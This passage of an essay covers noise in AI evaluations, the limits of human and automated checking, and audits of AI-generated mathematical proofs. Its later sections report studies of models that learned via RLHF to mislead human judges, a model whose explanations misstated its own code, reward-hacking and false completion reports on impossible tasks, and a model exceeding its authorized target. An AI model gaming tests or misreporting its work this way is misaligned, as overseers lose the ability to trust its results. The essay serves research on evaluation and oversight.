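| Cheap | A unit test, which runs one small piece of a program | A quick opinion from an expert |
| Expensive | A frontier-scale training run to try out a new method | A month of work by a panel of specialists |
| Fast | A proof kernel checking a short proof | A model grader scoring an answer |
| Slow | A clinical trial that counts survivors after five years | A journal review that takes a year |
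| Low noise | A unit test that gives the same result every time | People saying whether a photograph shows a bus |
| Noisy | A 20-game chess match | A conference's decision on a borderline paper |

When nobody can afford the training run that would test a claim about a training method, the claim rests on opinion for now. But a later run could show that the opinion was wrong, and people who disagree about the method can often agree beforehand on what the run would have to show. By contrast, no experiment would settle whether evasion counts as deception.

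### How many games a small difference takes

If a program wins each game with probability p, its win rate over n independent games will typically miss p by about one standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If two equal programs play 100 games without draws, the standard error of each program's score is √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points. A score of 52% is therefore only weak evidence that one program is better.

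Suppose the organizers want to distinguish a true win rate of 52% from 50%. They accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference between equal programs (95% confidence), and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). The number of games they need is

n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48)) / 0.02)² ≈ 4,900

With 4,900 games, the standard error is 0.5/70, or about 0.7 percentage points. The scores of equal programs differ from 50% by more than 1.96 standard errors only one time in 20, so the organizers announce a winner only if its score exceeds 51.4%. A program with a true win rate of 52% will exceed that threshold about 80% of the time.

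Halving the difference from a 50% win rate roughly quadruples the number of games needed to detect it. Detecting a 60% win rate takes about 200 games, while detecting 51% takes almost 20,000. Draws reduce the number needed because they make the results vary less. If half the games are draws, detecting a 52% score, with draws counted as half a point, takes about 2,450 games.

A program that scores 52% against its predecessor is only 14 Elo points stronger. If such gains add up, a program with ten successive improvements of this size would score about 69% against the original.

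If 52% of people prefer one chatbot's answers to another's, a researcher needs about 4,900 independent votes to show it. The formula for the number of votes does not depend on grounding.

### Noise in language-model evaluations

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from using one set of questions rather than another equally suitable set. Suppose model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, another 100 questions could easily put A ahead. Averaging repeated runs of the benchmark reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

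Researchers can reduce both effects on a comparison by giving the two models the same questions, comparing their results question by question, and averaging the scores of several answers to each question. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that these steps reduce the gap needed for statistical significance from about 11 points to between 2 and 4.

Many researchers have not taken these precautions. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested models that other groups had trained to reason better about mathematics. One popular benchmark, the 2024 AIME contest, has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. When the team ran models 20 times, changing only the random seed (the number that determines the random choices), scores on this contest varied by up to 15 points.

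Several reported gains shrank or disappeared when the team averaged results over ten seeds. The OpenRS paper had reported gains of 10–15% from reinforcement learning on a small model. In the retest, the original model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024, and the three OpenRS versions scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, which is no significant improvement. DeepScaleR, which started from the same model, scored 37.0% and also beat the original by 8 points on the 2025 contest. Reinforcement learning also produced clear gains on models with less previous training. The retest therefore showed that many papers had too few runs to tell whether the technique had helped, not that it fails.

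Scores on longer tasks are noisy too. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Across ten runs of the same agent with the same settings, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the models to always pick the most likely next token didn't help, because small numerical differences in the computation can still change a choice. In one case, two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run went straight to one file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and fixed the bug.

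At the typical noise level in that study, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. The problem predates language-model agents. Bjarnason and colleagues recount that Henderson and colleagues had trouble reproducing baselines in 2018, and that Agarwal and colleagues showed in 2021 that compute-heavy benchmarks had led researchers to settle for a few runs per task.

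Training also adds noise, which takes much more compute to average out. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained the same model three times, changing only the seed, and the spread in accuracy invalidated five conclusions the team had already written down. The paper estimated that confirming a 3.2-point effect would take about 40 training runs for each method. But other measurements barely changed between seeds. All three models reasoned in Greek, as intended, and at similar length.

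Scores on some benchmarks also vary much less than on others. *DERELAB* (2026), a reasoning benchmark that can generate new questions, reports scores for eight models on 20 freshly drawn sets of questions. No model's scores differed significantly between sets.

### Luck in the best of many scores

If a team scores 150 equally good training methods, the top score will be high purely by luck. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives a formula that can be used to estimate how high. The best of n scores lies about z standard errors above the mean, where a fraction (n − 0.375)/(n + 0.25) of a standard normal distribution lies below z. For 150 scores, the fraction is 0.9958 and z is about 2.6.

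If about 150 methods, each with a true score of 50%, are tested on a 500-question benchmark, the standard error of each score is 2.2 points and the winner will appear to score about 56%. The top results of Chen and colleagues, each picked from about 150, are biased upward in the same way. If the methods differ in true score, part of the winner's lead is real, and testing the winner again on new questions can show how much.

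Luck has more effect on which method scores best as ideas get cheaper to try. Chen and colleagues put the cost of one of their AI agents at about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Testing a hundred times as many equally good methods would raise the winner's lead, which is due to luck alone, from 2.6 to about 3.9 standard errors.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in systems that improve themselves. A small Qwen model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, scored them on a selection set, kept the best one if it beat the current version, and repeated this 20 times. Hu and Tang also scored the final instructions on 600 held-out questions. With a selection set of 16 questions, the system's own score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

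Scores on the smaller set always overstated progress, but using it didn't always lead to worse instructions. A larger set gave larger real gains in sorting questions by topic, while the difference for school mathematics problems was too small to distinguish from chance. Scores from GEPA, a widely used program for improving prompts, also overstated progress. With 16 questions, they implied a gain of 38.8 points on the sorting task when the real gain was 19.2.

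Hu and Tang recommend correcting the bias by scoring the first and last instructions on 64 questions not used in the selection. This removed the bias on average, with a tenth of the resources the search used. Any single estimate was still off by about 6 points, and measuring a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions.

The two NeurIPS committees chose few of the same papers for special presentations, so many of those papers were probably chosen partly because they happened to get favorable reviewers.

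### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasters find out quickly how well they did. A forecaster or a model predicts where the center of a storm will be in five days. Five days later, forecasters can measure the track error, which is the distance between the predicted and actual positions.

Google DeepMind's AI model has done very well on this measure. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) ranks it first for the 2025 Atlantic season, ahead of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecast in second. In the 2026 season, through September 6, the model's five-day track errors were up to 30% smaller than the center's, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Google DeepMind (2026) describes the improvement over earlier models as an extra day of warning, because its model's three-day forecasts are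 about as accurate as their two-day forecasts.

In October 2026, conventional models initially predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle. The storm came ashore in the Panhandle, near Destin. DeepMind's model did less well on the storm's strength, which a blend of several models predicted better. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, Meszaros (2026) quotes the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy, who is uncomfortable with not knowing why the model gets the right answer. Its track forecasts can still be checked without knowing why, by comparing the predicted landfall with the actual one.

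Quick outcomes also expose failures early enough to fix them. The European weather center's AI model predicted storms' paths well in 2025 but predicted their strength less accurately than a simple historical average did. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the strength errors by two-thirds in a test on the 2025 storms.

The outcomes don't decide what makes a good forecast, however, because someone has to judge how much accuracy to give up for steadiness. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its predictions jumped back and forth between updates. The center's forecasters deliberately change their forecasts gradually, which makes them somewhat less accurate, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that keeps moving. James Franklin, a former branch chief at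 the center who calculated the errors, thought the official forecast had settled on Lowell's path sooner.

### Deciding before the outcome arrives

Even with hurricanes, officials have to order an evacuation before they know where the storm will land. They rely on the opinions of forecasters who have seen how hundreds of earlier predictions turned out. Researchers whose outcomes take years get much less such practice.

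The essay *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that slow outcomes are a problem in most fields. Developers can't wait for a clinical trial each time a medical research AI proposes a drug, or for the next frontier training run each time an AI research system proposes a method. They have to reward the system on a quicker measure, and it may learn to do well on that measure without producing better drugs or methods.

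Suppose a new optimizer is claimed to speed up training of the largest models. A frontier-scale run with each optimizer would come close to settling the claim, but almost nobody can spare two such runs. Researchers instead train small models, which gives them a real outcome within hours or days, and then judge whether the advantage will hold at a larger scale. The claim therefore rests on expert judgment for months or years, even though an experiment could decide it, and a company may have chosen its optimizer by then.

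Researchers can check how well their quick proxies have predicted slower outcomes. *Signal and Noise* (2025) checks how well small models' benchmark scores predict large models' results, and finds that some benchmarks with little statistical noise still give scores that jump between checkpoints, the copies of a model saved at different points in training. A small model's lead on such a benchmark may therefore depend on which checkpoint was tested. Finding a better proxy this way still requires someone to have paid for the large runs it is meant to predict.

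### What money and time can remove

Spending more on a test can reduce random error, since more runs reduce prediction noise and more questions reduce data noise. Careful engineering removes some other errors. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that changing only the computing resources moved one Claude model's score by 6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks for agents. With tight limits, the system shut down some attempts for using too much memory. Anthropic advises skepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the setups match. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since recalibrated the time, processors and memory for each task in version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

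Repetition can't remove an error that every measurement shares. If the independent error in each measurement has standard deviation σ, and the shared error has standard deviation s, the average of n measurements has a typical error of

√(s² + σ²/n)

If the random error in each measurement (σ) is 10 points and the error shared by all measurements (s) is 5, a single measurement is typically off by about 11 points and the average of 25 by about 5.4. Even the average of a million measurements would typically be off by about 5 points, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared error.

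The shared error in a benchmark might come from faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, and every one of a thousand runs would include them. Reviewers might share a mistaken assumption they all learned as students. People can pay for an audit of the tasks or bring in reviewers from another field, but somebody has to suspect the problem first, and deciding whether a task is broken often takes judgment.

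Some delays are just as hard to reduce. A drug company can enroll more patients to get a more precise result, but it can't observe five-year survival in less than five years. Forecasters also have to wait for hurricanes to occur. The first Atlantic hurricane of the 2026 season, Isaias, came in October, and the error figures from early September combined Atlantic storms with those in the eastern and central Pacific. A developer who must decide next month whether to release a model can't have five years of evidence about how people will use it, and some outcomes that would settle whether it is safe are too dangerous to wait for.

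## Whether checking a result is easier than producing it

People who can't wait for a decisive outcome have to rely on the checks they can do beforehand. Many AI researchers hope these will be enough, because checking work often seems easier than doing it. Checking is easier in a useful sense only if the checker can reach a reliable verdict with less effort or skill than the work took.

### Answers that come with a certificate

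Suppose a conference has 100 talks, and each has to go in the morning or the afternoon. The organizers have 400 constraints, such as "talk 12 is in the morning, or talk 40 is in the afternoon, or talk 77 is in the morning". There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible timetables, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and no known method is guaranteed to find one that meets all the constraints quickly for every problem of this kind. But anyone can check a finished timetable by going down the list of constraints. Computer scientists call a timetable that meets them all a satisfying assignment.

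Factoring a number can take much longer than checking the factors. Finding two factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but multiplying 83 by 97 to check them takes a moment. In 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues used about 2,700 years of processor time to factor a 250-digit number called RSA-250. A laptop can multiply the two factors to check the result in a tiny fraction of a second.

The timetable and the factors are certificates, and so is a formal proof. A certificate is evidence that people can check with a simple procedure, without trusting whoever produced it.

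### What P versus NP leaves out

People often cite the P versus NP question in computer science to support the idea that checking is easier. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, "Does any timetable satisfy these constraints?" is in NP.

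Every problem in P is also in NP, but no one has proved whether the two classes are the same. Most computer scientists believe they differ, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but not quick to find. In a September discussion on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), a reader was still arguing about how soon a proof might come.

Whether P equals NP matters for mathematics because NP includes problems such as deciding whether a formal statement has a proof of at most a million lines. If P equaled NP, and the algorithm for such problems were fast in practice, computers could find proofs of reasonable length about as easily as they check them. Kurt Gödel raised this possibility in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann.

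Whether P equals NP matters much less for research in general. The two classes concern how the difficulty of a problem's hardest cases grows with its size, so a particular timetable may be easy to find even if the classes differ. Membership in NP also guarantees a short, checkable proof only for "yes" answers, so if no timetable works, there may be no short way to show it. Similarly, one lie would refute the claim that a model never deceives anyone, but no short list of honest answers would establish it.

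NP contains only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check, so citing NP can't show that a typical research question is one of them.

### The optimistic case

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that evaluation is easier than generation across many fields. People can tell who won a game they play badly, and can choose a good phone without knowing how to build one. Leike acknowledged that reviewers of academic papers often disagree, but pointed out that reviewing a paper takes far less time than doing the research. If evaluation is also easier in alignment research, people could safely use the work of AI systems that are better at such research than they are, as long as they can recognize which work is good.

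In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes as a "law" that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. Wei considers a task easy to verify if people agree on what a good solution is and the check is fast, works on many solutions at once, has little noise, and can rank solutions by quality. A proof kernel does well on all of these except the last, since it only accepts or rejects.

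Wei recognized that some tasks are harder to check than to do. For example, checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei also noted that people can make later checks easier by preparing something in advance, such as an answer key or a test suite. This preparation may not save much total effort when checking a single solution, but it saves a great deal when the same tests check a million.

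### Knowing what could go wrong

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued against the general principle in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually halts. This is easy, since a program that prints "hello" and stops will do. But Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

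The example shows that the principle has exceptions, but checking is hard there because the checker must handle every possible program. A programmer who writes a program without loops can explain why it must halt, and the explanation is easy to check. The checker has difficulty only when a complicated program comes without an explanation.

Wentworth's more practical objection is that a checker has to know what could go wrong. Wentworth gives the example of a portable air conditioner with a single hose, which blows some of the room's air outside, so warm air leaks in to replace it. Buyers feel the cold air from the machine and give it a good review, and many never think about the leak. They can compare prices and noise, but that doesn't help them find a fault they haven't thought of.

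Leike's phone buyers may have the same problem, because they can judge the screen but not the security of the software. The objection is especially serious for research, where a paper can be wrong because of something it doesn't mention. If a reviewer asks an AI system whether a paper has missed anything, the reviewer can usually confirm a real gap that the system names, but an answer that nothing is missing gives the reviewer nothing specific to check.

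Still, a buyer who has heard about the leak can test for it with a thermometer. So a checker may not need to know everything that could go wrong, as long as somebody else knows and has a reason to point it out.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed getting that help from a second AI system. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Training rewards each model for winning, which encourages it to expose the other's mistakes.

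Suppose one model presents an argument with 1,024 steps, far too many for the judge to read, and a second model disputes the conclusion. The first model states its intermediate result at step 512, and the second picks the half to dispute. They divide that half in the same way, and after ten rounds a single step remains. The judge reads only that step, and the argument fails if the step is wrong.

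A judge limited to polynomial time can settle problems in NP with a certificate from one adviser. Irving and colleagues showed that in an idealized debate between two perfectly skilled debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. PSPACE contains NP and is probably much larger.

A small experiment tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When two debaters arguing for different digits chose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

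The method depends on the second model being able to find the mistake. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics problems in which this kind of check failed. A dishonest debater could build a long argument for a false conclusion, with every step looking plausible. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false, so some step had to be wrong, but couldn't tell which one.

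If an argument has 1,024 steps and one mistake, an honest debater who guesses which half to challenge in each round has about a 0.1% chance of ending on the bad step, so the judge will almost always see a sound step. The judge could distrust any long argument, but would then reject the correct ones too.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The second model estimates how likely each step is to be true, instead of having to locate the mistake. They proved that honest debaters can win under this rule if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. It is unclear whether real arguments about alignment are stable.

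A formal proof avoids the problem because the kernel checks all 1,024 steps, so nobody has to know where to look.

### Seven hundred manuscripts in a day

Both sides could test their positions on mathematics in 2026, because AI systems produced the same kind of result in some forms that were much harder to check than others. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). On October 6 the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems.

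OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and that the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting statements. The Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that such a cascade was unsurprising and that people would probably find more errors.

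None of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code. This is only weak evidence for trusting formal proofs, because all three withdrawals came from one error. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so a randomly placed error would more likely than not have been in a paper without it.

Lean code also verifies only the theorem it states. According to Xena, 290 of the results came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily think the main theorem had been verified.

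### An error in the checking

*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes a smaller collection that OpenAI had released in August. The company estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000. Its model then formalized the results in Lean, and human reviewers began reading the manuscripts.

One early review said that a condition in a lemma about quantum games was reversed. The lemma required the average probability of *failure* in the remaining games to exceed a threshold, but the reviewers read it as the probability of *success*. Only a bar over a symbol distinguishes the two, and the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped it. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, which might have had a counterexample. The reviewers withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page.

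Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), who were involved in the mistaken review, describe this case in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, a survey of 18 reviews of the ten chapters. No confirmed error in a main result survived, but the reviews varied a lot in depth. Two reviewers of a chapter on the volumes of convex bodies found no error, yet one asked for minor revisions and the other for major ones, because the proof skipped too much for anyone to verify it fully.

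One chapter gained support without anyone having to reread its proof. OpenAI had shown that it is hard even to approximate a solution to the closest vector problem, which is to find the point in a grid-like set nearest to a given point. A later paper by Song proved that even much cruder approximations are hard to find. If the two papers use the same definitions and assumptions, Song's theorem implies OpenAI's. Sienicki and Sienicki consider this the strongest outside confirmation of any of the ten results, although Song's proof needs checking too.

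### Proofs written for people

Formal proofs are still the exception, and most mathematicians write proofs for human readers. The First Proof challenge, introduced in *First Proof* (2026), tests AI systems on research questions whose answers mathematicians have found but not yet published.

OpenAI entered the first round in February, but couldn't reliably tell which of its model's proofs worked. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company initially thought its answer to the second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after seeing the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

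*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, for which the organizers recruited 30 expert referees to grade 39 solutions from four systems, with at least two referees on each solution. Referees who weren't sure how serious a gap was had to ask whether another specialist could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction. If so, the proof needed only minor revisions and passed. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems.

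The referees often found that a solution covered the routine steps in great detail and glossed over the hardest one. In some solutions, the justification for a crucial step was an appeal to "standard arguments" or a citation of papers that didn't contain the result. A proof like this is harder to check than an ordinary one because the referee has to work out whether the missing step is true, which may be most of the original problem.

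Whether checking was easier than producing depends on who produced the result. The mathematicians who contributed the fifth problem had spent four to five weeks solving it, while the referees did most of their work at a two-day meeting. But GPT-5.5 Pro produced its answers for about $12 per problem, according to *ProofCouncil* (2026). Thirty referees spent two days on 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. At that rate, the 722 manuscripts from October would take about 1,100 days of expert time, assuming they are no longer or harder than the First Proof solutions.

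The third round, in October, took this into account. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that an incorrect proof could receive a negative score, while a blank page received zero. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), ProofCouncil, a system built by academics, solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. ProofCouncil had solved six in June, but the problems and scoring were different, so the results aren't directly comparable.

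These successes slightly complicate Wei's law. AI systems have become good at writing proofs that only experts can check, but checking those proofs has not become correspondingly easier. The improvement in writing proofs may come from skills learned on problems with checkable answers.

Models can do some of the checking, but they also miss errors. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that earned a gold medal at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad with 30 of 42 points. Its own model graders and a separate jury of models both gave credit for its proofs of Problems 3 and 6, but the official graders gave each proof one point out of seven.

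A checker can still be useful when the producer is unreliable. The mathematician Ernest Ryu spent about 12 hours over three days working with ChatGPT on a simplified version of a problem from 1983. ChatGPT kept producing incorrect proofs, and Ryu kept the correct parts and gave them back to it. "I had to play the role of the verifier," Ryu said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. A few days later Ryu had solved the full problem. But Ryu was an expert who had already tried the problem several times, and someone with less experience might have kept the wrong parts.

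### The work of making a proof checkable

Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much changing the form of a proof can help the checker. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into intensive checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles took about a year to repair, partly with Richard Taylor's help. The corrected proof appeared in 1995 and was 129 pages long.

Claude's formal version follows a later simplification of Wiles's argument. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, writing about six billion tokens in 11 days. The agents spelled out steps that Wiles's readers had to supply for themselves, and added little or no new mathematics.

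Even then, checking took some effort. Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who was leading a human project to formalize the theorem, to look at the result. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. As Buzzard recounts on Xena, Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory before the code would compile. Compiling it took a lot of computing power but no understanding of number theory.

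Fermat's theorem also has an unusually short statement, which a mathematician can compare with the formal version in a minute. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Understanding the formal statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

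Formalization can also find mistakes in work that people have already read. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a published proof in quantum complexity theory where a misprint had made one condition too weak. The published version required a certain number to be at least *md*, but a later step needed at least 400*md*. Lean would not accept that step without the factor of 400, which a human reader could easily overlook. The conclusion still holds under the corrected condition.

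How much easier a result is to check than to produce therefore depends heavily on its form. A formal proof takes more work to write than a prose proof but much less to check, and AI has greatly reduced the extra work of writing one.

### Research that can't have a certificate

Experimental results can't come with proofs, but researchers can share them in a form that is easy to recheck. For example, anyone with the code for one of the winning methods in Chen and colleagues' study can retrain the small model and score it again in little more than half an hour, without repeating the agents' search. For a single frontier-scale training run, checking the result is hardly easier than producing it, because repeating the run takes about as many resources as the original.

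Arguments about what results mean are harder to put into a checkable form. Suppose an AI system writes a 60-page case that a new model is safe to release. A program could confirm that the numbers match the experiment logs, a reviewer could look up each cited paper, and a second model could debate the first and attack the weakest steps in its case. These checks would leave the reviewer with less to judge, but the case also depends on the claim that it leaves out nothing important. There is no easily checked proof of that claim, just as there may be none that a scheduling problem has no solution.

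Leike's comparison of reviewing time with research time is therefore least reassuring for this kind of work. A reviewer can read the 60 pages in a day but may need to know the subject as well as the author did to notice what is missing.

Developers could respond by asking the producer of a safety case to list its assumptions, give separate evidence for each one, and state what observation would show it to be false. They could also penalize bad submissions, as First Proof did. But a penalty works only if somebody eventually finds the error, and First Proof had experts who could compare submissions with the mathematicians' own solutions.

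## Why judgment should weaken as AI surpasses its evaluators, and whether outcomes hold

First Proof's referees could catch mistakes because they were experts judging work on problems that other mathematicians had already solved. If AI systems come to know more than any available referee, some mistakes will get through because nobody can spot them. This is a reason to rely more on tests, proof checkers and other outcome checks, provided those checks remain reliable as the systems improve.

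### The argument in four premises

1. A judge's verdict depends on which faults the judge notices.
2. The verdict of an outcome check does not depend on what anyone notices. A program that gives the wrong output fails its test even if nobody can find the bug.
3. As AI systems surpass their judges, a larger share of the faults in their work will be ones the judges can't notice.
4. Training a system to win approval discourages the faults that judges notice and leaves the ones they miss.

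If all four are true, judgment-grounded checks should weaken as AI surpasses its evaluators, and only those checks.

The fourth premise makes the problem worse than a gap in knowledge alone would. Suppose a model runs an experiment five times and it works once. The model can report all five runs or only the good one. Training makes selective reports rarer if the judge always discovers the missing runs and gives those reports low scores. But if the judge never discovers them, the selective report looks more impressive than the honest one, so training can make such reports more common even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

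### A rising acceptance rate

Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 papers, half of which are sound, and accepts 90% of the sound papers and 10% of the unsound ones. Then a stronger AI system starts writing the papers. Half are still sound, and the judge still accepts 90% of those, but the mistakes in the others are harder to see, so the judge accepts 60% of them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sound papers accepted | 450 | 450 |
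| Unsound papers accepted | 50 | 300 |
| All papers accepted | 500 (50%) | 750 (75%) |
| Sound share of accepted papers | 90% | 60% |

An editor who sees acceptances rise from 50% to 75% might think the research has improved. If the editor still believes that the judge accepts only 10% of unsound papers, the share of submissions that are sound, q, seems to follow from

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.75

This gives a q of about 81%, but the true figure is still 50%. The editor would also calculate that 97.5% of the accepted papers are sound (0.9 × 0.8125/0.75), but only 60% are.

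Planting papers with known mistakes would correct the editor's estimate only if the planted mistakes were as hard to see as the real ones.

A stronger system might also make fewer mistakes. If about 86% of its papers were sound, 90% of the papers the weakened judge accepted would be sound. People could then rely on accepted papers about as much as before, but mostly because of the system that wrote them, since the judge would have raised the sound share by only about four percentage points.

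### Why people may miss errors in AI research

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect judges to miss more errors in alignment research when AI agents produce it. One, the fourth premise, is that training on human feedback optimizes for approval much more heavily than human researchers do, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones people don't spot.

Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't. For example, an agent might write a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) and save it in a file called "scheming_test.py" that the model under test can read. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to look for it. Models can also recognize who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model might recognize a test from details that no human reviewer would check.

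The file name is a fairly weak example, because once someone has thought of the problem, a program can search for revealing names. A solution to alignment might depend on concepts people don't have, or on rules of thumb that a model learned from more data than anyone could read. That would be a more serious problem, because reviewers can't find mistakes in an argument they can't follow.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that people can still fairly easily catch many of the errors current models make. Their argument is mostly a prediction about harder tasks and stronger systems.

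Human judgment was unreliable long before AI. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether. Bowkis and colleagues credit Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 with forcing physicists to abandon this idea. Outcomes can correct a whole field's judgment, but this correction also needed a new theory, which came 18 years after the experiments.

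### Judges who were misled

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the fourth premise directly. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The researchers gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct, then compared their decisions with the known answers.

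RLHF made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long passages and by 18.3% on programming problems. The evaluators would probably have done better with more time, and the models were much weaker than current ones, but nobody had intended to train a misleading model. On the programming problems, running the code exposed errors that people had missed, as the second premise implies.

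In a more recent example, the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes running Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, on a benchmark that tempts agents to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model. The benchmark's grader had marked some attempts as cheating, but peralice skimmed the model's comments on them and concluded that the grader had a bug.

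The grader was right. Fable 5.2 had described its solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the differences affected what the code did. The model's explanation had nearly persuaded a careful person to reject a correct verdict. Comparing the explanation with the code resolved the question, but peralice had to suspect a problem first.

### Cheating on impossible tasks

Outcome checks also face pressure from training, because a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to tamper with them.

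Developers can measure this tendency with impossible tasks. A coding problem with no legitimate solution gives an honest model no way to pass, so a model that appears to succeed must have cheated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers two sets of such tasks, one in coding and one in operating a computer through its screen. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card, gives these rates:

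| Model and task | Cheating, ordinary instructions | Cheating, told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, computer use | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Bowkis and colleagues cite two further results from 2026 system cards. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing the task in 29% of attempts. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the GPT-5.5 figure counts false reports about the result rather than attempts to cheat.

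These rates are high, but they don't show that cheating rises with ability. Mythos Preview was more capable than Opus 4.6 and cheated less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports an even larger drop on a test of whether models go beyond what they are allowed to do when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

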